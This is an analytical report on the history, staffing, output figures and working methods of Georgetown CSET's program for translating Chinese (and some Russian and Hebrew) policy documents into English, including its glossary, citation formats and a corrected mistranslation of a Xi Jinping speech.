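# Georgetown CSET's Chinese translation program: history, staff and working practice

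## How the program began and grew

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Since 2019, its staff and contractors have translated Chinese laws, government plans, speeches and technical documents into English, along with a smaller number of documents from Russia and a few other places. CSET posts many of the translations on its website for free. The work seems to have no official title. CSET has called it a "translation function", a "translation capability" and a "translation service", and this report calls it the "translation program". Most public information about the program's size comes from CSET's annual reports, which it writes for donors and policymakers and which naturally present the work favorably. The credits and occasional dates printed on the translations allow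 a partial check of those reports.

### Founding and money

*CSET at Three*, the center's account of its first three years, dates CSET's founding to January 2019 and its public launch to that February, when it opened its website and announced a $55 million founding grant. The first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence community. Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, and CSET named Dewey Murdick as director that July. CSET's list of supporters from those years begins with Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker. New funding in August 2021 brought the total above $100 million through 2025. CSET wrote that this support let its researchers work "without the constraint of short-term contracts". A standing translation office is easier to maintain with such funding than with contracts that each pay for a single study.

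CSET planned to spend its first two years on artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced computing, according to its description of itself in early reports such as Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues' *Agile Alliances*. It added a biotechnology program in August 2021.

### The case for translating

CSET's leaders say translation was part of the plan before the center had much of a staff. According to the director's letter in *CSET at Three*, CSET had two employees in December 2018 and was ready to spend what it took to "gather, fuse, and translate primary data sources" on a scale large enough to answer policy questions about AI. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and became its interim executive director in 2025, lists foreign-language proficiency among the skills central to its approach "from the beginning".

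The early documents support both letters on this point, which matters because the letters were written years later and organizations tend to remember their plans as tidier than they were. By about September 2019, when CSET released its first research papers, it already had an employee with the title of Translation Lead.

*CSET at Three* gives the reasoning behind the effort, arguing that studies of other countries' technology too often run into the "soft encryption" of foreign-language material. Chinese ministries post a great many such texts on open websites, but a congressional aide who reads no Chinese cannot use one until a skilled linguist has spent a few days translating it. "Soft encryption" is an intelligence officer's metaphor, which suits a center whose first director came from IARPA. The center's annual report *CSET at Five* (CSET, 2023) made the same case, arguing that foreign-language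 sources hold information "largely inaccessible to U.S. researchers and policymakers".

The US government once did much of this work itself. Its Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated speeches, newspaper articles and official documents from across the Communist bloc during the Cold War and slowly lost its funding afterward, according to The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*. The article also reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a new federally funded translation center first among its yearly recommendations. A bipartisan group of legislators had introduced a bill for an Open Translation and Analysis Center in the summer of 2021. CSET called the proposal "a vindication of our model" and said it would gladly work alongside such a center.

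Others were already translating Chinese technology policy when CSET started, and CSET built on their work. The oldest translation in CSET's web listings has footnotes citing English versions of two other Chinese AI documents, both translated by DigiChina, a project then at the think tank New America. One was the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, probably the best-known Chinese policy document in the field. CSET's description of its translation capability as "unique among our peer organizations" is therefore hard to accept without some qualification. Its standing offer to translate on request, for its own analysts and for outsiders, may have set it apart.

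### The first translations

CSET's web listings show the early translations in order but without dates, so the dates have to come from the documents. The oldest entry is *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction*, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 1 August 2019. The notice explains how Chinese companies can win approval to build shared AI platforms. CSET's introduction mentions ten platforms that companies launched in late August, so the posted English version dates from late August 2019 at the earliest.

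In one of CSET's listings, which run from newest to oldest, this notice appears below the post on the George T. Kalaris Intelligence Conference, which CSET co-hosted in September 2019. So it went up earlier than that post, within a window of a few weeks. The translator was Ben Murphy, CSET's Translation Lead, who had joined that year.

SASTIND's *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects* (2018) appears directly above the conference post. SASTIND, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, is China's defense science agency. The document describes, for universities and institutes, the military-related research that the agency will fund. This translation has no date either, but its source note uses the yuan-to-dollar exchange rate of 30 September 2019. The next post up quotes a CSET fellow on China's "recent military parade",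 which fits the parade in Beijing on 1 October. The translation was probably finished within a few days of 30 September.

There is one good reason to trust an exchange-rate date as a sign of when a document was translated, though it is unusual evidence. A few months later, CSET translated the Chinese State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016). That translation has both an exchange-rate date and an explicit translation date, and both are 8 January 2020, the earliest translation date printed on any of these first documents.

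In autumn 2019, CSET posted a local government plan for military-civil fusion (the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military technology development), Russia's national AI strategy, a bill from Taiwan's parliament on leaks of sensitive technology, an Education Ministry plan for training AI talent, and a plan for technology transfer. A national strategy for education reform came next. Another CSET listing places it between a Thanksgiving reading list and a memo dated December 2019, so it went up around the end of November. The national innovation strategy followed in December or early January, and CSET lists the five-year plan for science and technology next. The listings show the order of posting, but a translator may have finished any of the texts earlier.

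Several of the originals were old by then. The education strategy dates from July 2010, and the five-year plan, from July 2016, had only a year left when CSET translated it. The program seems to have spent part of its first months on a backlog of basic texts that policymakers had lacked in English.

The listings show eleven public translations, including the five-year plan. CSET had probably commissioned many more. The file name of the five-year plan begins with "t0085", so if CSET numbers its translation jobs in sequence from one, it had opened about 85 of them by 8 January 2020. CSET does not explain the numbers, however, and the sequence could have gaps or include jobs that it later dropped. If the estimate is right, about one job in eight had led to a public translation by that point, a much lower share than CSET reported later. The most likely reason is that the program put the needs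 of CSET's own analysts ahead of publication.

### What CSET has counted

CSET has published five yearly or multi-year reports on its own work that bear on the program, and only two include a running total of translations. The *2022 Year in Review* mentions continued "translation investments" and notes that the US-China Commission cited some of the translations in its annual report to Congress, but it has no count. In the *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Murdick wrote of "dozens of translations" published that year. The report for 2025 has no figure for translations.

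| Account | Translations made | Translations public |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, *CSET at Three* (about the start of 2022) | 357 since 2019 | 118 since 2019 |
| CSET, *2022 Year in Review* | no figure | no figure |
| CSET, *CSET at Five* (end of 2023) | 510 since 2019 | 192 since 2019, with "25+" in 2023 |
| CSET, *2024 Annual Report* | no figure | "dozens" in 2024 |
| CSET, *2025 Annual Report* | no figure | no figure |

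The larger number in each pair counts every document CSET translated, including those that only its analysts or the people who requested them have seen, and the smaller counts those on the public website. Copyright accounts for much of the gap, since CSET posts only what it is free to post. The totals of 357 and 510 also differ slightly in scope, probably by a handful of texts. *CSET at Three* describes the 357 as translations of documents from China and Russia, while *CSET at Five* calls the 510 simply documents and lists one from Israel among its examples.

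The public share of CSET's translations rose from 33 percent in the earlier report to 38 percent in the later one. Between the two reports, CSET made 153 translations and published 74, equal to nearly half the new output. Some of the 74 may have been older translations that CSET released late.

The program had also slowed down. *CSET at Three* has no date, so the yearly rates are approximate. The first 357 translations took three years counting from CSET's founding, or about 120 a year. Counting from the August 2019 notice, the rate was closer to 150. The next 153 took about two years, or between 70 and 90 a year depending on when CSET compiled the first total. The yearly pace therefore fell by at least roughly a quarter, and it may well have halved. The file number also suggests a slowdown. If CSET had opened 85 jobs by January 2020, it made about 270 more translations in the following two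 years, far more than in the two years after that.

CSET posted about 50 translations a year up to the start of 2022 and an average of 37 a year over the next two years. By its own figure, a little over 25 of those 74 came out in 2023, which leaves between 45 and 50 for 2022. On these figures, the number of public translations dropped in 2023, probably after the total number of translations had begun to fall.

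### From 2024 to 2026

CSET has given no figure for translations made since the end of 2023, so for later years only the number of published translations is known, and only roughly. "Dozens" in 2024 should mean at least 24, which would be about the same as in 2023.

The best evidence for 2025 and 2026 is the publications index on CSET's website. A third-party copy of that index from April 2026 lists 231 translations, 39 more than CSET's total at the end of 2023. This is an average of about 17 a year, less than half the rate of 2022 and 2023. If at least 24 of the 39 were published in 2024, at most 15 were published in the following fifteen months. These figures are tentative because they rely on a third-party copy, and a count of CSET's own index should replace them.

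Even an accurate count of the index would include some translations out of English, which CSET also files under "Translation". Examples are a Hungarian version of its own report on the foreign technology China wants and a Chinese version of a speech that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave at Georgetown in 2023. There are few of these, but they affect the count more as the yearly numbers shrink, and CSET may have included them in the "25+" for 2023.

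The program was still running in late 2025. CSET's *Translation Snapshot: Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, one of its short posts grouping translations by theme, includes a draft Chinese standard on AI training data that CSET translated on 7 November 2025. Readers could still request new translations through a form. In spring 2026, CSET's index included an article on a speech Xi Jinping gave in November 2025 at a Politburo study session on internet censorship.

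CSET has not mentioned the slowdown. A shortage of staff or money does not fit the first part of it, because CSET grew from 53 to 63 full-time employees between *CSET at Three* and *CSET at Five* and still had money from its large funding round. Money could matter more in recent years. Open Philanthropy was the only donor in the top tier ($10 million or more) in the 2024 report, and it is not among the donors CSET thanks for gifts made in 2025.

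A simpler explanation for the early drop is that the backlog ran out. China issues a limited number of five-year plans and national strategies, and once CSET had the main ones in English, its translators had only new documents and specific requests to work on. The number of finished translations is also a poor measure of how much Chinese text CSET reads. By the end of 2023, CSET was using machine translation for large volumes of documents that needed only a rough reading. In 2025, its researchers worked through thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, few of which would need a polished English version.

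## Ben Murphy and the people who translate

Ben Murphy has run the translation program since 2019, and his name appears in its credits from the first translation to late 2025. CSET has also paid an outside firm for much of the first-draft English, asked its own researchers to help with editing, and used software for the bulk reading.

### Murphy's career

Murphy came to CSET after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, according to his CSET staff biography, *Ben Murphy*. He had worked there as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor, project manager and translation manager, so he had already held a job much like his one at CSET. CSET does not disclose which part of the agency he worked in or what he translated there. He has a bachelor's degree in history from Reed College and a master's in East Asian studies from Harvard. He speaks fluent Mandarin and has studied at National Taiwan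 University in Taipei and Fujian Normal University in mainland China.

The American Translators Association (ATA), the main professional body for translators in the United States, has certified Murphy as a translator from Chinese into English. The certification is listed in the speaker notes for an online session he gave in February 2025, the ATA Chinese Language Division's *Online and Offline Resources for Chinese into English Translation* (2025). Murphy and Eve Zhu, a conference interpreter, showed other translators where to find reliable English for technical terms, Communist Party jargon and company names. Murphy or CSET probably supplied most of the biographical facts in both places. The certification is better supported, because the ATA awards it and the ATA's Chinese division published it.

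The speaker notes describe Murphy as a "translation project manager and editor", mainly for English versions of Chinese documents on the AI industry and technology policy. CSET's annual report for 2023 calls him "an expert Chinese linguist" who leads the translation effort, which is also true but could suggest that he does most of the translating.

Murphy's title changed from Translation Lead to Translation Manager between 31 March 2021, the date of a translation with the old title, and December 2022, when CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on Russian AI policies used the new one. He edited translations under both titles, and there is no sign that his job changed. The old title is still in the heading of his *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, a public word list with entries that he revised as recently as March 2026.

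CSET lists Murphy under Data Science, a team it described in 2023 as consisting of data scientists, data research analysts, software engineers, and "survey and translation specialists" who work with researchers across the center. Translation is therefore available to someone studying biotechnology or the AI workforce as well as to the China analysts. Murphy is also on the same team as the people who run CSET's machine translation.

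### Who gets the credit

CSET's translations usually open by crediting the translator and the editor. A company, Etcetera Language Group, Inc., translated several of the big early documents, including *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (Russia's national AI strategy), the *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*, and the five-year science and technology plan from China's State Council. Murphy edited all three.

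Etcetera was still working for CSET a few years later. It translated a Russian economics ministry notice, published by CSET as *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and an Israeli cabinet decision on screening foreign investment, published as *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2023). A CSET researcher and Murphy edited each translation.

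CSET instead credited Murphy as both translator and editor on two 2025 translations, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* and *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*. Both are reports by Xinhua, China's state news agency, on study sessions that Xi Jinping held for the Party's top leaders, the first on AI and the second on governing the internet.

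| Document | Language | Date of English version | Translator | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's AI strategy | Russian | autumn 2019 | Etcetera | Murphy |
| China's innovation strategy | Chinese | around December 2019 | Etcetera | Murphy |
| China's five-year science and technology plan | Chinese | January 2020 | Etcetera | Murphy |
| Russian ministry notice on AI | Russian | March 2021 | Etcetera | Ryan Fedasiuk, Murphy |
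| Israeli decision on foreign investment | Hebrew | February 2023 | Etcetera | Murphy, Rita Konaev |
| Xinhua report on Politburo AI session | Chinese | April 2025 | Murphy | Murphy |
| Xinhua report on Politburo internet session | Chinese | December 2025 | Murphy | Murphy |

The table's seven credits, out of more than 200 public translations, are too few to show whether CSET stopped using Etcetera sometime after early 2023 and Murphy took over. Murphy had also translated the first document, the 2019 notice on AI platforms, and a division by type of text fits all of the credits just as well. He may keep short Chinese texts for himself and send out long ones and anything in another language. Neither of the 2025 documents is the kind of text that CSET would have most reason to send out, so Etcetera may still be its main contract translator.

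Speed would be one reason for Murphy to translate the short texts himself. Xinhua published its report on the AI session on Saturday, 26 April 2025, and Murphy's translation is dated the following Monday. Within about a week of the session, Stanford University's DigiChina project had gathered specialists to discuss Xi's remarks in its *Forum*, which refers readers to Murphy's translation. Hiring a contractor and editing the result might well have taken longer than translating the report.

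CSET's file names give a rough idea of how much work the translators do. CSET seems to number its translation jobs in order. The five-year plan's file from January 2020 is t0085, the Russian notice of March 2021 is t0267, and the Israeli decision of February 2023 is t0495. At a steady pace between the last two, the count would have been near 360 at the start of 2022, which is close to CSET's own total of 357 from about that time.

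If the numbers do count jobs, CSET opened about 11 a month between January 2020 and February 2023. One person could hardly have translated all of that, let alone edited it. The two Politburo reports are numbered t0643 and t0665, which works out to only about three new jobs a month between April and December 2025. At that rate Murphy could do a fair share of the translating himself, especially if many of the texts were short. CSET would then need contractors less than it once did, even if it never decided to drop them.

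CSET seems to depend on Etcetera for knowledge of Russian and Hebrew. Murphy's biography mentions no foreign language except Mandarin, yet he was the only editor of the translation of the Russian AI strategy. Unless he also reads Russian, he could not have checked the draft against the original, only improved the English and questioned passages that made no sense.

The later documents had a second editor who may have filled that gap. Fedasiuk, then a research analyst, worked on the Russian notice, and Konaev, then CSET's deputy director of analysis, worked on the Hebrew decision. CSET does not say whether it chose them for their languages or for their knowledge of the subject. Etcetera's individual translators are anonymous in all of these credits, so readers cannot judge their qualifications and must trust the firm and the editors.

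### What "in-house" means

CSET's standard description of its Translation Snapshots credits the translations to "CSET's in-house translation team". CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) on China's five-year plan calls them "CSET-produced". Murdick, in a LinkedIn post about the glossary, praised "an expert translation team". The annual report for 2023, however, describes CSET's research on foreign technology policy as using documents "translated by a CSET expert linguist", in the singular.

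These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the credits do not fully support any of them. An outside firm translated several of the best-known documents, so a single CSET linguist did not translate everything, and "in-house" cannot mean that CSET employees write all the English drafts.

The phrase fairly describes who controls the work. A CSET employee edited every translation in the table, and CSET publishes the results under its own name and asks readers of the Snapshots to send corrections and comments to Murphy personally. CSET staff did all of the work on some documents.

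The meaning of "team" is less clear. It could mean Murphy and the contractors, or Murphy and the researchers who help him edit. CSET may also have had other translators on staff whom it did not credit, since its 2023 report refers to translation "specialists" in the plural. But Murphy is the only person in these credits with a translation title. CSET most likely has a very small translation office, perhaps just Murphy, that manages a larger group of outside translators.

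### Murphy as author and adviser

Murphy also works on CSET's research. In its annual report for 2023, CSET describes him as "a resource for all things China-related" who contributes as "an author, reviewer, and sounding board". Most of his reviewing and advising has no public record, so CSET is the only source for how much of it he does.

Murphy's staff page links to *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021), a study of AI contracts in the Chinese military, and *Chokepoints* (May 2022), on technologies that China has to import. It also links to a tracker of Chinese government budgets and two publications on guidance funds, which are public-private investment funds that China's government uses to back strategic technologies. CSET does not specify on that page what he did for each one. A listing does not prove authorship, because the list also includes news items about other people's articles that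 cite CSET's work. However, CSET describes him as an author, so he probably wrote or co-wrote at least some of these studies.

*Chokepoints* is the closest of them to his main job. It draws on a 2018 series of articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, on 35 technologies for which China depended on imports. CSET made the articles available in English for the first time, so translation was a large part of the research.

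The oldest item on the list is a summary of how Chinese media reacted to three American moves on AI in the fall of 2019, including new trade restrictions on Chinese surveillance companies. Between mid-November 2019 and late January 2020, CSET's researchers searched Google, Baidu and the messaging app WeChat for Chinese commentary and reported the main arguments in English. The summary also explains how much official weight each outlet has. For example, it says that an unsigned editorial in a city Party committee's newspaper conveys the city leadership's view, but a signed column there does not represent the Party line. A translator who knows such conventions can help an analyst avoid mistaking one columnist's opinion for policy.

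Murphy's judgment sometimes appears in the translations as well. In October 2025, the Party leadership approved its priorities for China's next five-year plan, and Xinhua released an official English version within days. CSET still made its own translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. CSET explains in an opening note that it did so because, in the translation manager's opinion, Xinhua's English "glosses over much of the nuance" of the Chinese. Few outsiders can check that opinion, but CSET labels it as one and links to an archived copy of Xinhua's version.

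### Where machines come in

CSET has combined human and machine translation almost from the start. The media summary from early 2020 mentions "machine and human translation capabilities for Chinese and other languages", along with several researchers who could read Chinese.

In 2023, CSET's data team used Google's cloud translation service to translate documents automatically in bulk. CSET called the results "rough-and-ready". An analyst can use such translations to find the few documents that matter among thousands, but they are much less suitable for a law or a Party document, where an argument may depend on the exact wording.

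Language models play a larger part in Scout, a free tool for following Chinese technology news. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET initiative that builds public data tools, released it in September 2023. Scout covers twelve Chinese outlets, from state newspapers to private technology sites, and adds articles CSET's analysts come across in their own reading.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, editors first screen out articles that are vague or redundant, or that merely repeat foreign news. Software then extracts and translates the title, author and other basic details, and a machine learning model drafts a short and a long summary in English. An editor checks the summaries against the Chinese article, corrects them and adds subject tags. A second editor reviews everything before publication.

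The summaries go through two rounds of human review, but ETO warns that they may still contain errors and advises against citing them in published work. Scout has no full translations of its own, but it links to the original articles and to Google Translate versions. It is therefore mainly useful for finding documents, and someone who needs a dependable English text still needs a translator.

Scout also has its own staff. ETO credits sixteen current and former editors, none of whom appears in the translation credits above, and lists Murphy only among the people who reviewed and tested the tool. Scout was still running in the summer of 2026, when ETO published *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of the editors' favorite articles from May to July. One article from that June is numbered 6099. If Scout numbers its articles in order, it had summarized about nine times as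 many texts in under three years as the translation program had taken on in six.

CSET does not appear to have stated publicly, in 2025 or 2026, whether language models now draft the translations it publishes. The credits do not settle this, because a translator who corrects a machine's draft may still be credited as the translator. Murphy's name on the two Politburo reports is compatible with either way of working. CSET has the means to use models for drafts, since Scout's editors have been correcting a model's drafts since 2023. The only hint that it does not use them for its translations is weak. When Murphy and Zhu advertised their session for translators in February 2025, they promised dictionaries, official English versions of Party slogans and tools for translating company names, but did not mention language models.

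## How a document is translated, edited and published

Much of what outsiders can learn about CSET's translation process comes from the standard layout its translations share. *State Council Notice on the Publication of the National 13th Five-Year Plan* (2020) is a good example. It is the English version of China's science and technology plan for 2016 to 2020. Etcetera drafted the translation and Murphy edited it.

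### The cover page

The cover page opens with a three-sentence synopsis that helps readers find the part of the long plan they need. According to CSET, the first half describes the technologies the government wants to fund, and the second half covers changes to how China organizes, pays for and popularizes science.

Below the synopsis, CSET lists the title in English and Chinese, the author (the State Council, China's cabinet), the source (the central government's website) and a link to the Chinese text. CSET gives the source date as 28 July 2016, the date on the notice. The web address contains the date 8 August, so the government probably posted the plan eleven days after issuing it.

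The link leads to the live government page, which could move or disappear. By November 2020, CSET was linking to Internet Archive copies instead. Its covers from 2025 give both the original address and a link to a saved copy on Perma.cc, an archiving service, so readers can still check the translation if a ministry takes its page down.

The page next gives an exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar for converting the plan's sums of money. The rate is from the day of the translation, so it only roughly indicates what a sum was worth in 2016. CSET then notes that the translator added the footnote on page 5 and that the Chinese text has no footnotes. The page ends with the translation date and the names of the translator and editor.

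### Checking the English against the Chinese

In the body of the plan, the translator often puts the original Chinese in parentheses after an important term. The State Council describes China as already an "S&T power" (科技大国) that wants to become an "S&T superpower" (科技强国), where "S&T" means science and technology. The Chinese terms use different words, 大 ("big") and 强 ("strong"), a distinction that English readers might otherwise take for loose variation in wording.

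Square brackets mark explanations that are not in the original. For example, the plan refers to the "Four Comprehensivelys" without listing them, because Chinese officials already know them. The translator lists all four in brackets so that readers don't mistake the list for the State Council's own words.

The footnote on page 5 explains a slogan that had changed since 2016. The "two centennial" objectives are national goals for 2021 and 2049, the hundredth anniversaries of the Communist Party and the People's Republic. A reader in 2020 needed both the old and new definitions, so the translator gives the 2016 one in brackets and explains in the footnote that Xi Jinping revised the 2049 goal in October 2017. Xi added "beautiful" to the list of adjectives and called the future China a "superpower".

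CSET has since begun annotating its translations much more heavily. Its February 2026 translation of the Party's priorities for the next five-year plan has fourteen footnotes in the first nine pages, each labeled a translator's note and nearly all explaining terms. In one, the translator explains that 安全 can mean either "safety" (protection from accidents) or "security" (protection from deliberate harm), and that they chose between the two case by case. The choice matters for AI policy because an English reader may assume that a "safety" rule and a "security" rule cover different problems.

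According to another note, 强国 is now translated as "world power" in general geopolitical uses and as "powerhouse" for a particular kind of strength, as in "manufacturing powerhouse". Under this rule, the "S&T superpower" of 2020 would presumably be an "S&T powerhouse". The English for 全面建成小康社会 also differs, with "well-off society" in the 2020 translation and "moderately prosperous society" in the 2026 one. A researcher can find the phrase in both documents by searching for the Chinese, but not by searching for either English version alone.

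These aids do not catch every error. The 2020 translation puts China's research and development spending in 2015 at RMB142.2 billion, as does CSET's web version of the plan from China's State Council. That would have been about 0.2 percent of the economy. The plan's target for 2020 was 2.5 percent, so the correct figure is almost certainly RMB1.422 trillion. Chinese writers give large sums in units of 100 million, and translators easily misplace a zero when converting them.

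The covers also have smaller errors. In December 2020, CSET gave the Party's proposal for the previous five-year plan an English title with objectives for 2030, but the Chinese title directly below it has 2035. CSET's synopsis of the 2026 translation twice has the Party's Fifth Plenum approving the document, although the text has the Fourth. The mistake may be left over from 2020, when a Fifth Plenum approved the corresponding proposal.

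### The glossary

Murphy keeps terms consistent mainly by using the CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary, an online spreadsheet that CSET made public in December 2024 with more than 16,000 entries. It lists each Chinese term with its English translation, the translator's notes, the pronunciation and the date of the last change. Its Creative Commons license lets anyone copy and adapt it for noncommercial purposes if they give credit. Some entries have not changed since July 2021, so Murphy had been building the glossary for at least three years before its release.

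The shared glossary is most useful for names. Chinese writers use two names for Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran, and the glossary has an entry for each that gives the same English name. Two translators working years apart can then translate it the same way, and a reader who searches CSET's translations for the university will find both documents.

Chinese names often have no settled English version. 360智脑 is an AI model from the Chinese internet company 360, and the last two characters literally mean "smart brain". Murphy translates the name as "360 Smart Brain" but marks this as tentative because the company's website has no English. He notes that the *South China Morning Post* and others call it "Smart Brain". Another translator can see how certain the translation is and change it if the company announces a different name.

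A literal translation can also mislead. The Chinese name for the Soviet 9K33 air-defense missile includes the word for "gecko", which matches NATO's code name. The Soviet name was Osa, Russian for "wasp". Murphy uses "Osa" and mentions the NATO name in his note, so an English reader can look the missile up under either name.

For policy slogans, the glossary's note may be more useful than the translation. “20+8”产业 is easy to translate as "the '20+8' industries", but the phrase is meaningless to most people outside the southern city of Shenzhen. Murphy explains that it is a city industrial policy and lists all 28 items, from semiconductors to brain-inspired intelligence. Other notes are much less polished. The entire note on one Chinese Academy of Sciences project is "CAS thing", which suggests that the glossary began as a working file that Murphy kept mainly for himself.

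The glossary cannot make every translation uniform, and CSET translates some terms, such as 安全, differently depending on context. CSET has not explained how closely its contractors follow the glossary. Murphy edits their drafts, so he can apply it himself.

### What CSET publishes, and in what form

CSET says it posts translations of documents that are "not under copyright restrictions". The rest go only to its analysts or to the people who asked for them. The five-year plan clearly qualifies for posting, because Chinese copyright law does not protect official government documents.

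The copyright position is less obvious in other cases. In a Translation Snapshot on Chinese white papers about AI, CSET (2023) links to full translations of seven long reports. Qianzhan Industry Research Institute, a private market research firm, wrote one, and a think tank belonging to the online retailer JD co-wrote another. Companies normally hold the copyright in their reports. CSET may have had permission, or it may think it does not need permission to translate a report that a company gives away, but it does not explain its reasoning in the Snapshot.

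A public translation normally has both a web page and a PDF. The page for the five-year plan contains the entire text, while the page for a 2025 notice on rare earth exports has only the opening and links to the PDF for the rest (CSET, 2025). CSET still posts some short texts in full, such as the Xinhua report on the Politburo's AI session. The PDF is better to cite because it has page numbers and the full cover.

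CSET also links to other people's work on some pages. The page for a speech Xi gave to scientists in September 2020, for example, has a link to an independent translation by DigiChina. Comparing two independent translations is probably the best check available to someone who reads no Chinese.

Translation Snapshots help readers who do not know which document they need. Each one introduces a theme and lists the relevant translations with links, Chinese titles, dates of issue and translation, and usually a summary of a few sentences.

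The Snapshots can also contain news missing from the translations. In its December 2025 Snapshot on safety standards for generative AI, CSET (2025) lists five documents, three of them draft standards. CSET warns that China finalized all three in April 2025 and that two of the final texts did not seem to be publicly available. Someone who read only the translations could easily mistake a draft for the standard in force. CSET also comments on the policy, saying it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

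### How long it takes

CSET usually gives the dates of both the Chinese document and the translation, so readers can calculate the gap between them.

| Document | Issued in Chinese | Translated | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan for science and technology | 28 July 2016 | 8 January 2020 | 1,259 |
| Party proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan | 3 November 2020 | 1 December 2020 | 28 |
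| Generative AI safety requirements | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 |
| Draft standard based on those requirements | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 |
| Draft standard on AI training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 |
| Xinhua report on Politburo AI session | 26 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 2 |
| Rare earth export controls | 9 October 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 0 |
| Xinhua report on Politburo internet session | 29 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 13 |
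| Party proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan | 28 October 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 108 |

The gap includes any time before CSET took an interest in a document, so the longest gaps have little to do with translation speed. CSET did not exist when China issued the five-year plan. The gap for the training data standard was 583 days, probably because CSET decided late to translate it, perhaps once it was clear that the final text was not available.

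The short gaps better show how fast CSET can work when it hurries. Murphy translated and edited the fastest three himself. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) concerns export controls that extend to products made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or related technology, which was urgent news for foreign manufacturers. ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, released an emergency episode in which the analyst Chris McGuire said the controls were announced "last night". The transcript links to CSET's translation, so analysts had an English text almost immediately.

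CSET's two translations of Party five-year plan proposals give the closest comparison of turnaround times. The 2020 translation took four weeks, and the latest took more than fifteen. Etcetera drafted both, so the firm was still working for CSET in 2026. The later translation has extensive notes, and CSET had less reason to hurry because Xinhua's English version was already out.

### The correction to Xi's speech in *Qiushi*

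Xi Jinping gave a speech on economic strategy to a Party commission in April 2020. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published it on 31 October, and CSET published its translation on 10 November. The translation contained an error in a sentence that many people outside China cared about.

In the speech, which CSET published under a long title beginning *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies*, Xi called for making international production chains more dependent on China. The disputed words are his stated purpose, 形成对外方人为断供的强有力反制和威慑能力. The Chinese text is on a site run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

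In CSET's first version, China was to develop "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". After readers objected, CSET changed the sentence on 16 November so that China was to have a strong "countermeasure and deterrent capability against foreigners who would artificially cut off supply [to China]". The change made foreigners, rather than China, the ones who would cut off supply first.

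The confusion comes from the word 对, which can mean "to" or "against". If it goes only with the next word, 外方 ("foreign parties"), the phrase is about cutting off supply to foreigners, but if it goes with the longer phrase 外方人为断供 ("foreign parties artificially cutting off supply"), the phrase is about deterring such a cutoff. The second reading is more natural, because a countermeasure has to be against something. The official English version of Xi's speech (2021), which *Qiushi* published two months after the correction, also uses this reading, referring to a "deterrent against attempts by other countries to sever our supply chains".

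CSET explained the change in a footnote on page 3 of the corrected PDF. The note gives the dates of the original and the correction, quotes the old wording in full, calls it "misleading" and credits the "astute readers" who objected. Moon of Alabama's *Lost In Translations* (2021), a post on a blog fiercely critical of US foreign policy, reproduces the note and both versions. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, quotes the corrected sentence almost word for word, which supports the blog's account. Matthew Pottinger, whose politics are opposed to the blog's, was a deputy national security adviser to President Trump and favors tight limits on chip exports to China.

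The footnote is very candid, but only people who open the corrected PDF will see it. CSET's web page for the speech has a synopsis and the opening paragraphs, but no notice of the correction. The synopsis does give the correct meaning, which is that Xi wants other countries to depend on China so that they will not start trade wars with it.

The English text on the CSIS site still has the old wording and no correction note. It evidently came from CSET, because both texts begin with the same typo, in which Xi has "presided over many meanings" instead of "meetings". According to Moon of Alabama, a speaker from Germany's trade promotion agency used the old wording at a business seminar in 2021, months after CSET withdrew it.

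Analysts still disagree about what Xi intended. Pottinger accepts that Xi "characterizes these moves as defensive" but argues that Beijing also uses other countries' dependence to coerce them. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, cites the same passage as an early sign of a plan to use supply chains as a weapon. The official English translation is of limited help because it replaces Xi's call for greater dependence on China with a call to "deepen China's involvement in global industrial chains". CSET's original and corrected translations are both closer to the Chinese on that point.

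## Which documents are chosen and how they serve research on China

CSET's choice of documents starts with requests from its analysts and from outsiders. CSET says it translates "significant foreign-language documents on AI". It does not appear to have published a definition of "significant" or a list of accepted and refused requests, so readers can seldom tell who requested a particular document or why.

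Readers can sometimes infer from the dates who chose a document or why. CSET staff probably picked the October 2025 notice on rare earth exports themselves, because Murphy translated it the day it came out, leaving outsiders little time to request it. In May 2020, CSET translated two white papers from the same Chinese standards institute two days apart. One was already more than two years old, and the most likely explanation is that an analyst was studying AI standards.

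### What CSET translates

National plans are the best-known group of translations. CSET counts the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, and the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* among the program's "greatest hits". It has since translated the Party's proposal for the next five-year plan. These documents set out what the leadership wants, usually in broad terms.

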